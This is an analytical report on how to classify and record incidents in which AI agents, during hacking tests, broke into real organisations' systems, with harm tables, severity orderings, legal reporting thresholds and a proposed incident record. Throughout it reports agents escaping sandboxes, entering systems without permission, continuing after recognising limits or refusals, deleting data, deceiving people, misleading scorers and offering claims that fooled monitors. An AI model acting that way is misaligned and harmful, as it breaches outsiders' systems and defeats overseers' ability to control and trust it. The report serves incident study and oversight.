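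A model's written statements can mislead about what it knew, even when there are many of them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A person classifying the incident from the same text could make the same mistake. Anthropic now says that its July claims about what its models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models said.

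Other methods can supplement the text, but they also have weaknesses. A model's answers to follow-up questions change with how the questions are worded. Replays with altered evidence don't depend on the model's honesty, but they can't reproduce the original conditions exactly. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A grade supported by several methods deserves more confidence than one based on a quotation alone.

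Usually only the developer can judge what the model knew. Anthropic has withheld all but the Mythos 5 transcript to protect the affected organisations, and outsiders can't check Google's account of Gemini without its transcripts. Public sources often lack much simpler facts. Kumar and colleagues had to mark the agent's tool access as unknown in all 487 of the registry's records. A field for what the model knew also needs an "unknown" option, separate from "unaware", and the record should state who made the judgement.

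System owners can't read the model's reasoning, but their logs may record what the agent had been told before it got in, such as the Medicare portal's refusals. A refusal doesn't prove that the agent understood it was unwelcome, but an investigator can confirm it without relying on the developer.

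## Classifying by harm

Suppose the furniture maker's agent logs in to the timber supplier's database, looks at one page and leaves without copying anything. The supplier has no identifiable loss, but if it finds out about the login, it has to cancel the password and check what else the agent could have reached. People who classify incidents disagree about whether the login is itself a harm or only something that can lead to harm.

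According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 counts an attempt to get unauthorised access as an attack in its own right, alongside attempts to destroy, expose or steal something. But this is a definition of an attack, and an attack can fail and harm nobody.

The OECD's incident monitor went further, classing Anthropic's first three cases as an incident, not a hazard. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* bases this on the break-ins being "a direct harm to property". An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD warns that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views. The entry also isn't quite consistent, since it lists rights and reputation as the types of harm but not property.

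It seems best to treat unauthorised entry as a wrong to the owner in itself, and to classify the harm by what happened to the owner's data and systems. Measuring harm only by the owner's later losses would make a well-hidden intrusion look less harmful than a clumsy one, because an owner who never notices an intrusion spends nothing on repairs. Counting every entry as realised harm would give the same label to glancing at some file names and copying customers' messages.

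### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort the damage from unauthorised access by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it. Integrity means nobody has wrongly altered data or software. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

| Case | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
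|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents took credentials, private code and users' private data | Agents altered a private code repository, but nobody merged the change | No lasting loss reported |
| Opus 4.7 | The model took credentials, email addresses and chat histories | It deleted a user account | The system stopped responding; the cause is unclear |
| Mythos 5 | The model took a security company's credentials and entered its database | Its package ran on 15 outside systems | No loss reported |
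| WorkOS | The agent copied business contacts and customer communications | No change reported | No loss reported before WorkOS restricted the tool |
| Medicare portal | The agent reached aggregate statistics and file names | The government says that it wrote files; unconfirmed | No loss reported before the portal went offline in response |

Every case involved a loss of confidentiality, but the losses differ greatly. Accounts of the Medicare portal case differ even on the basic facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, while iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* refers to "public and non-public files". The difference matters because a file's name reveals much less than its contents. Investigators were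 still working out how far the agent had gone when Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) described the case in late September.

Integrity matters most when other people rely on the altered system. Hugging Face distributes models and software to many developers, so a hidden change to either could have spread widely. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and no problems when it checked its published software.

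The clearest loss of availability in that case was to OpenAI's own package server, which stopped working under the agents' heavy use. A record should list damage to the operator separately from damage to outsiders, who never agreed to take part in the test.

Stolen credentials are hard to classify by harm. Stealing a credential breaches confidentiality, but until the owner revokes it, someone could also use it to alter data or shut down a system.

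### Attempts, entries and realised harm

Another way to sort the cases is by how far they got:

- In attempted access, the agent tries to get in and fails, as on Epoch AI's website.
- In access without known consequence, the agent gets in, but nobody has found any effect. Two of the four outside accounts that OpenAI reported in July seem to belong here, since its agents only read from them.
- In access with realised harm, a real party suffers a consequence. Hugging Face, WorkOS and the company that Opus 4.7 attacked all did.

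The Medicare case could go in either of the last two groups. The information was not particularly sensitive, but the government had to investigate, and the portal went offline. If the investigation and outage count as consequences, the case involved realised harm, though much less than the WorkOS breach.

A failed attempt can still cause another kind of harm. AISI's agent failed to get its malicious code into the open-source project, but it deceived real people and took up their time.

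These classifications need a date because the known harm often grows. On 16 July Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI's August report described a much deeper intrusion, in which agents took users' private data. Anthropic's July report on Opus 4.7 did not mention the deleted user account. Anyone who classified either case from the first announcement would have rated it too low.

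### CSET's line between actual and potential harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a more general framework, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). It requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently.

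In a harm event, the harm definitely occurred. In a harm issue, it did not occur but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light:

- If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss.
- If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue but not a near miss.

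In CSET's version for the AI Incident Database, an event is a near miss only if luck, chance or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning. If Epoch AI's normal defences stopped the agents, the attempt on its website would be a harm issue but not a near miss.

#### An intrusion that injures nobody

A company counts as an entity, so an intrusion can be a harm event even if no person is hurt. The kind of harm is less obvious. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish tangible from intangible harm. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm, such as stolen intellectual property, lost privacy or a damaged reputation, usually can't be observed directly.

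Most of the harm the agents did to outsiders was therefore intangible. The tangible harm would be mainly the money owners spent on investigation and repair, if that counts as financial loss.

In the AI Incident Database version, CSET recorded only three types of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment of protected groups, and harm to rights or democratic norms. It left privacy violations for a possible later edition. It also did not separate events from issues for intangible harm, because the source reports often lacked the detail needed to do so.

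In the WorkOS breach, the copying of customer records might fit under rights, or under no category at all. The forensics firm's fee could more easily qualify as tangible harm. A coder following the scheme might therefore class the breach as a harm event because of the fee, although the customers would care much more about their records.

Hoffmann and Frase designed the framework so that others could add categories, and a catalogue of intrusions should add at least privacy and loss of control over a system. They also left severity and spread for later work. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work, so it did not label the 2026 cases.

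### An ordering of severity

In its July update, OpenAI used a simple ordering with three levels: a "platform-level compromise", such as the one at Hugging Face; the use of individual accounts on other services; and the use of public web tools without any compromise. This is a sensible measure of depth, but it doesn't cover what the agent took or how long it stayed.

Six facts that investigators can often establish give a fuller picture. The levels below are one possible way to grade them.

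| Fact | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | One account or tool | A live database or server | Administrator control across several systems |
| Kind and amount of data | Figures or file names that identify nobody | Contact details, or a few credentials | Private messages or files, or credentials for many services |
| Changes left behind | None reported | Changes that somebody blocked or reversed | Lost or altered data, with no recovery reported |
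| Spread | The system owner only | The owner's customers or users | Other organisations' systems or accounts |
| Time undetected by the owner | Under a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
| Cost of repair | Changing a password or setting | Taking a service offline, or hiring investigators | Rebuilding systems |

Cost appears as a type of work because owners have rarely published a sum. Applied to the five cases, the levels come out like this:

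| Fact | Hugging Face | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | WorkOS | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Changes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, or 2 if the agent wrote files |
| Spread | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Time undetected | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 | 3 |
| Repair | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | 2 | 2 |

The levels shouldn't be added up, because there is no basis for treating a step in depth as equal to a step in time. A safer rule is that one case is more severe than another if its level is at least as high on every fact and higher on at least one. By that rule, the Hugging Face intrusion was more severe than the WorkOS breach, but it can't be ranked above the Medicare case, because the Australian government took much longer to learn of its intruder.

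#### Where reasonable orderings disagree

Anyone ranking all five cases has to decide which facts matter most. A security engineer might compare depth first and use spread to break ties, while a privacy regulator might compare the data first and use the changes left behind to break ties.

| Rank | Depth, then spread | Data, then changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugging Face | Opus 4.7 |
| 2 | Mythos 5 | Hugging Face |
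| 3 | Opus 4.7 | WorkOS |
| 4 | WorkOS | Mythos 5 |
| 5 | Medicare | Medicare |

Mythos 5 drops two places when the ranking puts data first, because its package reached 15 outside systems but the public accounts describe little personal data. WorkOS rises because the only tool the agent entered collected information from several sales and support systems.

On the evidence so far, the Hugging Face intrusion was the most severe of the five, although the right-hand column ranks the Opus 4.7 incident first. The Opus 4.7 incident ranks higher only because the model deleted a user account. The agents at Hugging Face controlled far more and took a wider range of data, but three levels are too coarse to show that difference.

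The Medicare case comes last in both columns, and would stay there even if investigators confirmed that the agent wrote files. It would come first only in a ranking that started with how long each incident went undetected. The prime minister called the case a "hack", but Novaknown fairly concludes that the rhetoric goes beyond the established facts.

The severity of the harm also differs from how worrying the model's behaviour was. Anthropic judged in July that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact among its cases, and later found Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying. Both judgements can be right, because a reckless model may happen to do little damage.

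### Who noticed the intruder

The cases differ sharply in whether the owner knew about the intrusion. An owner that doesn't know can't cancel the stolen passwords, warn its customers or close the route the intruder used.

| Case | How the owner found out | Time from first access |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | About two days |
| WorkOS | An employee noticed unusually heavy use | Five days |
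| Medicare portal | OpenAI told it | 84 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic told the two organisations it could reach | Up to nearly four months |

Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It then had AI agents analyse the attacker's action log, which took hours instead of the usual days. After commercial models refused the work, it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

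Few organisations have that kind of equipment and staff, and even Hugging Face found something to improve. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

By contrast, the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, even though its models had used only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, those organisations might never have found out, and "no known harm" would have reflected only the lack of an investigation.

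Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. CX Today's *The Next CX Security Risk May Be the AI Agent* reports that Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident and that the company found it only in August, more than six months after the intrusion. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs of AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for a compromise that develops slowly. By August, a system owner that kept its logs for only six months could no longer have checked what the model did in January.

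The statistics also depend on which intrusions are detected. Nobody noticed the WorkOS agent's first visit at the time, and there might be no public record of it if the agent had stopped there. Owners are probably more likely to notice harmful intrusions than harmless ones, so a catalogue built from their reports would make the typical intrusion look worse than it is. Searches by developers partly correct this, but only for the developers that search and publish what they find.

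### When the law requires a report

Governments have set their own thresholds, and most depend on serious harm. The table lists them as of December 2026. The answers in the last column are interpretations, and a regulator might answer differently.

| Rule | In force? | What triggers a report, in outline | Would the Hugging Face case meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Since 2 August 2026 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Probably not |
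| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, Commitment 9 | Yes, for companies that signed it | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or certain deception of the developer | Not on harm; arguable on deception |
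| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, after amendments | No duty yet |

**Article 73** does not cover the case, mainly because of the kind of system involved. It applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, while OpenAI's agents were general-purpose models in an internal test. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the reporting duty already applies, even though the main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

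**Commitment 9** fits better because it concerns general-purpose models and covers their whole life cycle, including before release. Reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The main doubt is whether the code covers this case, because an internal prototype never meant for sale did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, and that may be enough for the code to apply.

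**SB 53** comes close to describing the Hugging Face incident but sets a very high threshold for harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An incident is reportable on this ground only if such a risk has caused harm. Nobody has reported harm near that scale at Hugging Face.

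The law's deception trigger applies, even without an injury, when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents got round controls, and some tried to mislead the automated scorer. But exploiting a flaw in a sandbox isn't obviously deception, and METR found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people.

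**The RAISE Act** was not yet in force when the Hugging Face intrusion happened. The original bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, had a broader trigger than the amended version. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The intrusion would have been more likely to meet that test, even though nobody was hurt.

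## What a consistent incident record needs to contain

Few of these cases would trigger a legal duty to report, so people counting or comparing them rely mostly on public catalogues. The catalogues often list one event several times, differ on what counts as one incident, and omit how many runs ended without trouble.

### One event, several entries

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects news stories automatically and uses an AI system to write the summaries and choose the labels. It has at least three entries on Anthropic's July disclosure. One, from 30 July, covers Anthropic alone. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, from 10 August, also covers OpenAI and Meta. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from 1 September, is about Anthropic again. The three entries have different labels, even though they cover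 the same break-ins by Anthropic's models.

| Entry | Developers | Types of harm | Task of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Rights; reputation | Other |
| 10 August | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Rights | Goal-driven organisation |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Economic or property; reputation | Event or anomaly detection |

A search of these entries for economic harm would find only the last one. Its task label, anomaly detection, is also wrong because it describes a program that looks for intruders, and in this incident Claude was the intruder.

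At least ten entries, dated from 21 July to 27 August, deal wholly or partly with OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Some of them conflict:

- *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives 11 to 13 July, which matches OpenAI's account.
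- *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network.
- *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) blames a new mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI and METR trace the intrusion to agents working on ExploitGym. The entry may come from a news story about the product that mentioned the intrusion in passing.

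In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to AI failures, using 9,705 entries from three catalogues: 7,027 from the OECD monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. They did not remove duplicates between catalogues. They accept that a single catalogue may "occasionally" list an event twice, but a famous case can have ten entries. Because the OECD monitor starts from news stories, its totals partly measure how long the press covers an event.

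### Runs, owners and disclosures

Even without duplicates, two careful people could count the same disclosure differently. Anthropic's July review found three incidents, which took place in six runs and affected three organisations. By September the totals were four incidents and seven runs.

The AI Incident Database gives each of Anthropic's incidents its own number, so three affected companies produced three entries. It puts all three intrusions in Google's case under one number. OpenAI's July intrusion also has one number, although the agents entered accounts at four services besides Hugging Face.

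| Disclosure | Runs or agents | Owners entered | Entries in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 runs | 3 | 3 |
| Google | 3 runs | 3 | 1, apparently |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | About 700 agents | At least 5 | 1 |

On the database's count, Anthropic has three times as many incidents as OpenAI in this table. Counting owners reverses the order.

The database groups an event with an earlier one, as a "variant", if the causes, harms and AI system are all the same. This rule works for the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked one company. It is less helpful when hundreds of agents cooperate against several system owners, because each attack is then part of a single operation rather than a repeat of an earlier one.

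### Why one in 47,002 is not a failure rate

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to one in 47,002. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents gives one in 23,501. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, about one in 12. Taken at face value, AISI's rate per run was roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's.

The comparison is almost meaningless. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's total how many of those runs also had a task the model couldn't finish, which seems to have mattered in most of the cases. AISI's later agents also used what an earlier one had left behind.

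The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody's system, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, most of which failed. If AISI's only successful case was the brief entry into one person's isolated environment, its rate of unauthorised access falls to one in 122, and the gap between the two organisations' rates shrinks tenfold.

Anthropic's denominator has also changed. Its wider search found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts had little to do with hacking, and including them lowers the rate.

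A usable rate would cover runs with the same kind of task, the same route to the internet and the same model. AISI's figures come closest because they can be separated by model, but its figure for Mythos 5, nine affected runs out of 43, covers only two challenges over four days.

### What existing schemes record

The AI Incident Database has the most useful public records of these cases, partly because a named editor writes notes on them. Each record has a description, a date, the linked reports, and lists of who developed the AI system, who deployed it and whom it allegedly harmed. The database also avoids one cause of duplication by letting a single report link to several incidents. Wired's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), for example, is linked to three.

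The fixed fields fit less well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), on Mythos 5's harmful package, gives the incident date as 30 July, the day Anthropic announced the case. The editor used that date because Anthropic had not published the real one. The note explains this, but a chart of the date field will show three break-ins on the day of a press announcement. The list of "implicated AI systems" also includes PyPI, a software registry.

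The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), on the Hugging Face intrusion, lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed, omitting the Modal customer and the people whose accounts the agents used. It still lists an "unidentified pre-release" model, a description that OpenAI corrected on 28 July. The editor's notes are more current. They include a reconstruction of the agents' activity that researchers at a group called Parse published on 25 September. According to the reconstruction, the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack.

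Many incidents in the AI Incident Database also have labels, assigned by software, from a causal taxonomy developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The database's *MIT* page defines three questions and counts the answers across 988 incidents.

| Question | Answers | Difficulty in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: what was the main cause? | AI 699; human 281; other 8 | The set-up and the model were usually joint causes |
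| Intent: was the outcome expected in pursuing a goal? | Unintentional 560; intentional 416; other 12 | OpenAI's agents meant to get into Hugging Face; OpenAI did not mean them to |
| Timing: was the system in use by end users? | After deployment 958; before 22; other 8 | GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but these agents ran in an internal test |

An incident record needs to specify whose intent it describes, because the agent and its operator can have different intentions. It also needs to specify whether the run, as well as the model, was pre-deployment. Only 22 incidents, about 2%, are labelled as pre-deployment, so the taxonomy has rarely been applied to failed tests.

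Security organisations also have their own schemes. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems, and collects AI incidents. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes lists of the main risks in AI applications, such as hidden instructions and excessive agency. These schemes help people name a technique or a weakness, but they are less suited to cases where the AI is the intruder, because what the task allowed, who chose the target and what the model knew are not techniques. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that MITRE's earlier work on incident reports covers AI systems in general and not agents.

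### The proposal from 23 experts

In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues published a list of what a report on an agent should contain. Two lead authors wrote it with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. They designed the list for attacks on agents, but suggest that it could also be used for incidents that agents cause, and give OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases as examples.

| Element | What the report would contain |
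|---|---|
| **The agent and its path** | |
| Message histories | Everything the user and agent wrote to each other |
| Reasoning | All the text the model produced while reasoning |
| Data provenance | The origin and version of outside data, or a copy of it |
| Reads and writes | All data the agent read and every change it wrote |
| Theoretical autonomy | How independently the design let it act |
| Effective autonomy | How independently it acted in the incident |
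| **What the agent could do** | |
| Trust boundaries | Which parts of the system trusted which others, and the limits |
| Available tools | The tools it could use, with versions |
| Effective tool use | The tools it did use, with inputs and responses |
| Operating system | Its actions on the underlying computer |
| Identity | Whose identity and permissions it acted under |
| Delegation chain | Who passed the task to whom, back to the start |
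| Authentication tokens | The credentials it used |
| **Several agents together** | |
| Planned structure | The agents in the design and their functions |
| Actual structure | The agents that took part and what they did |
| Coordination rules | The protocols that governed their work together |
| Communication logs | All messages between agents |

The best idea in the table is to record planned and actual autonomy, tools and group structure separately. A form with one box for "architecture" would miss the difference in the Hugging Face case, where the plan was for many agents to work alone but the actual structure was about 700 agents with coordinators, recruiters and a message board.

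A complete delegation chain would also have helped when one OpenAI agent posted "GO" and another took it as authorisation, because it would have shown that no person had authorised the order. The record of reads and writes should include the agent's memory, which can change during a run. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm much more often after software condensed its record of its earlier work, and an investigator with only the final version of that record could not have seen why.

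All 17 elements in the table describe the agent. The table therefore covers the technical part of a record of unauthorised access, but omits whether the system's owner gave permission, what harm was done, and how long it took anyone to notice.

#### Privacy and leaks

A report with all these elements would contain a lot that nobody should publish. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an operator should keep from the part it should disclose, but leave open where to draw the line. For credentials, at least, the line seems easy to draw. A report needs only a label for the credential and a note of what it gave access to, and should not include a working password.

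They also expect people to attack the reporting system itself:

- A compromised agent could alter its own logs.
- An attacker who knows what the form requires could plan an attack that leaves nothing to report.
- Someone could break into a company just to make it file a report that reveals its secrets.
- A rival could file invented reports and compare them with published totals to work out what had happened to a competitor.
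- An agent that writes or analyses the reports could leak information from them.

In a post of 6 October, listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems are beginning to cover up misbehaviour.

To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues favour fixed categories over free text, as in VERIS, an existing vocabulary for security incidents. Each category should be broad enough to hold many cases, which is hard when there are so few cases of unauthorised access. For example, the three categories "Government health portal, Australia, June" are together enough to identify the victim.

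Companies that fear exposure may not report incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the European Union's aviation safety rules as a counterexample. These rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove names and avoid punishing the people who report.

### METR's collection of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower and selects cases by what the agent did, whether or not an outsider was harmed. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, including sandbox escapes and faked results.

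Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents that an AI agent searched, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also left out most of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests, keeping only the most interesting.

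METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In 25 incidents the agent showed some overreach and some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. OpenAI was not running such monitoring on its hacking tests in July.

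The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but not of how common it is or which company's models do it most. Nearly half the incidents came from Anthropic's documents, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the scores, including those for seven incidents that involved it. METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe incidents.

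#### The call for independent investigations

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR set out what an outside investigation of a serious incident should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also look into the origin of the behaviour, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded it and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

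To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR would also like experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter first inquiries to establish the basic facts.

This work has to be done outside the catalogue, but entries can include space for the results. If the entries are comparable, the catalogue can also help people decide which incidents are worth the effort.

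### A proposed record

The record below combines the distinctions in the earlier sections with the parts of the experts' proposal that suit unauthorised access.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Setting | Hacking test, other evaluation, training or everyday use; which safeguards were on |
| Operator | Who ran the agent and set its task, and any contractor |
| Permission breached | The system owner's, the operator's and the task's, each answered separately |
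| Enabling factors | The path out of the sandbox, the path into the owner's system, and conditions such as an unsolvable task |
| Target choice | A person, the agent or chance |
| Knowledge | Whether the model knew the system was real, and whether it knew it lacked permission, at entry and at the end |
| Autonomy | The longest stretch without approval, in steps and in time; any cooperation between agents |
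| Access gained | The furthest point the agent reached, or "attempt only" |
| Harm | Data taken, changes, lost service and repair work, with the date of the assessment |
| Detection and delay | Who noticed, and when the operator, the owner and the public each learned |
| Source | Who supplied each fact |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, field by field |
| Revision history | Each change with its date, and the old value |

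Each record should cover one operator, one system owner and one test or task. By this rule, the four Opus 4.7 runs make one record, which should note the number of runs. Google's case makes three records, and OpenAI's July intrusion makes at least five. Records from the same operation should share a label so that readers can count either operations or owners.

The package that Mythos 5 published is hard to classify under this rule because it ran on 15 outside systems, but the model is known to have used stolen credentials against only one company. That company's record could list the other systems as spread until someone shows that the model got into them too.

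The catalogue could list owners who want to stay unnamed by code, and only the people who run it would know their names. If Anthropic and OpenAI each reported in confidence the company behind their name clash, the codes would show whether it was the same company without identifying it.

#### Rules for filling it in

An incident record needs at least three different entries for missing facts. "Unknown" should mean that nobody has established the fact, and "not disclosed" should mean that somebody probably has but hasn't published it. "None found" should always include the name of whoever looked. For example, AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, states that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge", so the record should say "none found by AISI". If the exact date of an incident is unknown, the record should keep a range, such as "April to July 2026", and give the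 date of disclosure in a separate field.

A record can list several causes, in any order, and should note whether anyone has tested each one by removing it or has only inferred it. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's report lists five possible contributing factors. A coder has no good reason to pick one of them as the root cause, and the record should not assign percentages of blame.

**Merged reports**, such as a news story about three developers, should link to every record they concern without creating a new one. A new record should be created only for a new operator, owner or test. Under that rule, the OECD's ten entries on the Hugging Face intrusion would add links to existing records, and those records would list the claim about Codex as disputed.

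When sources conflict, the record should keep both values. The Decoder reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face in two and a half days, while another account gives the same number over four and a half days. The writers may be counting from different starting points.

A record can rate confidence in each fact as high if two parties with separate evidence agree on it, medium if one party has published detailed evidence for it, and low if it rests on a statement without evidence or a news report. The ratings will often differ within one record. In the WorkOS record, for example, confidence is high that the access happened but low about what the researcher intended.

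### Six cases filled in

In the tables below, (O) marks a cell that only the operator or its test contractor could fill. The system owner or another outsider could at least partly fill each unmarked cell. In four of the six cases, the operator had also developed the model.

| Field | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Opus 4.7 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hacking test, safeguards reduced (O) | Hacking test, filters off (O) | Hacking test (O) |
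| Operator | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular (O) | Google, with Irregular (O) |
| Permission breached | Owner's, operator's and task's | Owner's; the task set no limits | Owners'; task wording not disclosed |
| Enabling factors | Flawed shared server, unsolvable tasks, missed warnings, exposed credentials | Open connection, name clash, no stated scope, unsolved task (O) | Open connection, reported name clash, guessable or exposed logins |
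| Target choice | Agents (O) | Model (O) | Model (O) |
| Knowledge | Some agents recognised the limit and continued; share unknown (O) | Knew it was real; apparently unaware it lacked permission (O) | Believed it was the test; later recognised and stopped (O) |
| Autonomy | No approval of steps; about 700 agents cooperated (O) | No approval of steps; agents worked alone (O) | Not disclosed (O) |
| Access gained | Administrator control across several groups of machines | Live database | Three companies' systems |
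| Harm | Credentials, code and user data taken | User data taken, one account deleted | None found by Google |
| Detection and delay | Owner, about two days | Anthropic, July; exact delay not disclosed (O) | Irregular told Google in late July; entry in May (O) |
| Source | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | Anthropic | Google, Wall Street Journal |
| Confidence | High on access, medium on motive | Medium | Low on knowledge and harm |
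| Revision history | Model and motive revised, July to August | Deleted account and finding of misalignment added, September | None known |

The AISI column covers only the open-source project and the person who examined the code.

| Field | AISI | WorkOS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hacking test, filters off (O) | Researcher's hacking benchmark (O) | Information-search evaluation (O) |
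| Operator | AISI (O) | Unnamed researcher (O) | OpenAI (O) |
| Permission breached | Owner's; the task allowed internet use and stated no prohibitions | Owner's; operator's, by the researcher's account | Owner's; OpenAI says it did not intend the access |
| Enabling factors | Open internet, faulty prompts, no dedicated monitoring (O) | Exposed tool, weak credential; way out of the sandbox not disclosed | Web access; the portal's weakness |
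| Target choice | Agent, through a mistaken link with its task (O) | Unintended, by the researcher's account (O) | Agent (O) |
| Knowledge | Not graded here; AISI has the transcripts (O) | Not disclosed (O) | Not disclosed; it continued after refusals (O) |
| Autonomy | No approval of steps; later agents reused its accounts (O) | Not disclosed (O) | Not disclosed (O) |
| Access gained | Apparent brief entry to an isolated environment | Internal sales and support tool | Non-public files |
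| Harm | People deceived; no other harm found by AISI | Customer records copied | Investigation and closure; no access to patient records found |
| Detection and delay | AISI, three days (O) | Owner, five days | OpenAI, August; owner told after 84 days (O) |
| Source | AISI | WorkOS, forensics firm, researcher | OpenAI, Australian government |
| Confidence | Medium | High on access, low on intention | High on access, low on what the agent knew |
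| Revision history | None known | Attack reclassified as accident, November | Claim that it wrote files still open in late September |

In the first ten rows of the two tables, 35 of the 60 cells have an (O). These include every cell on setting, target choice, knowledge and autonomy, so outsiders can't check the facts on which the operational and misconduct views disagree. No cell on access or harm has an (O), because an owner that knows about an intrusion can examine its own systems.

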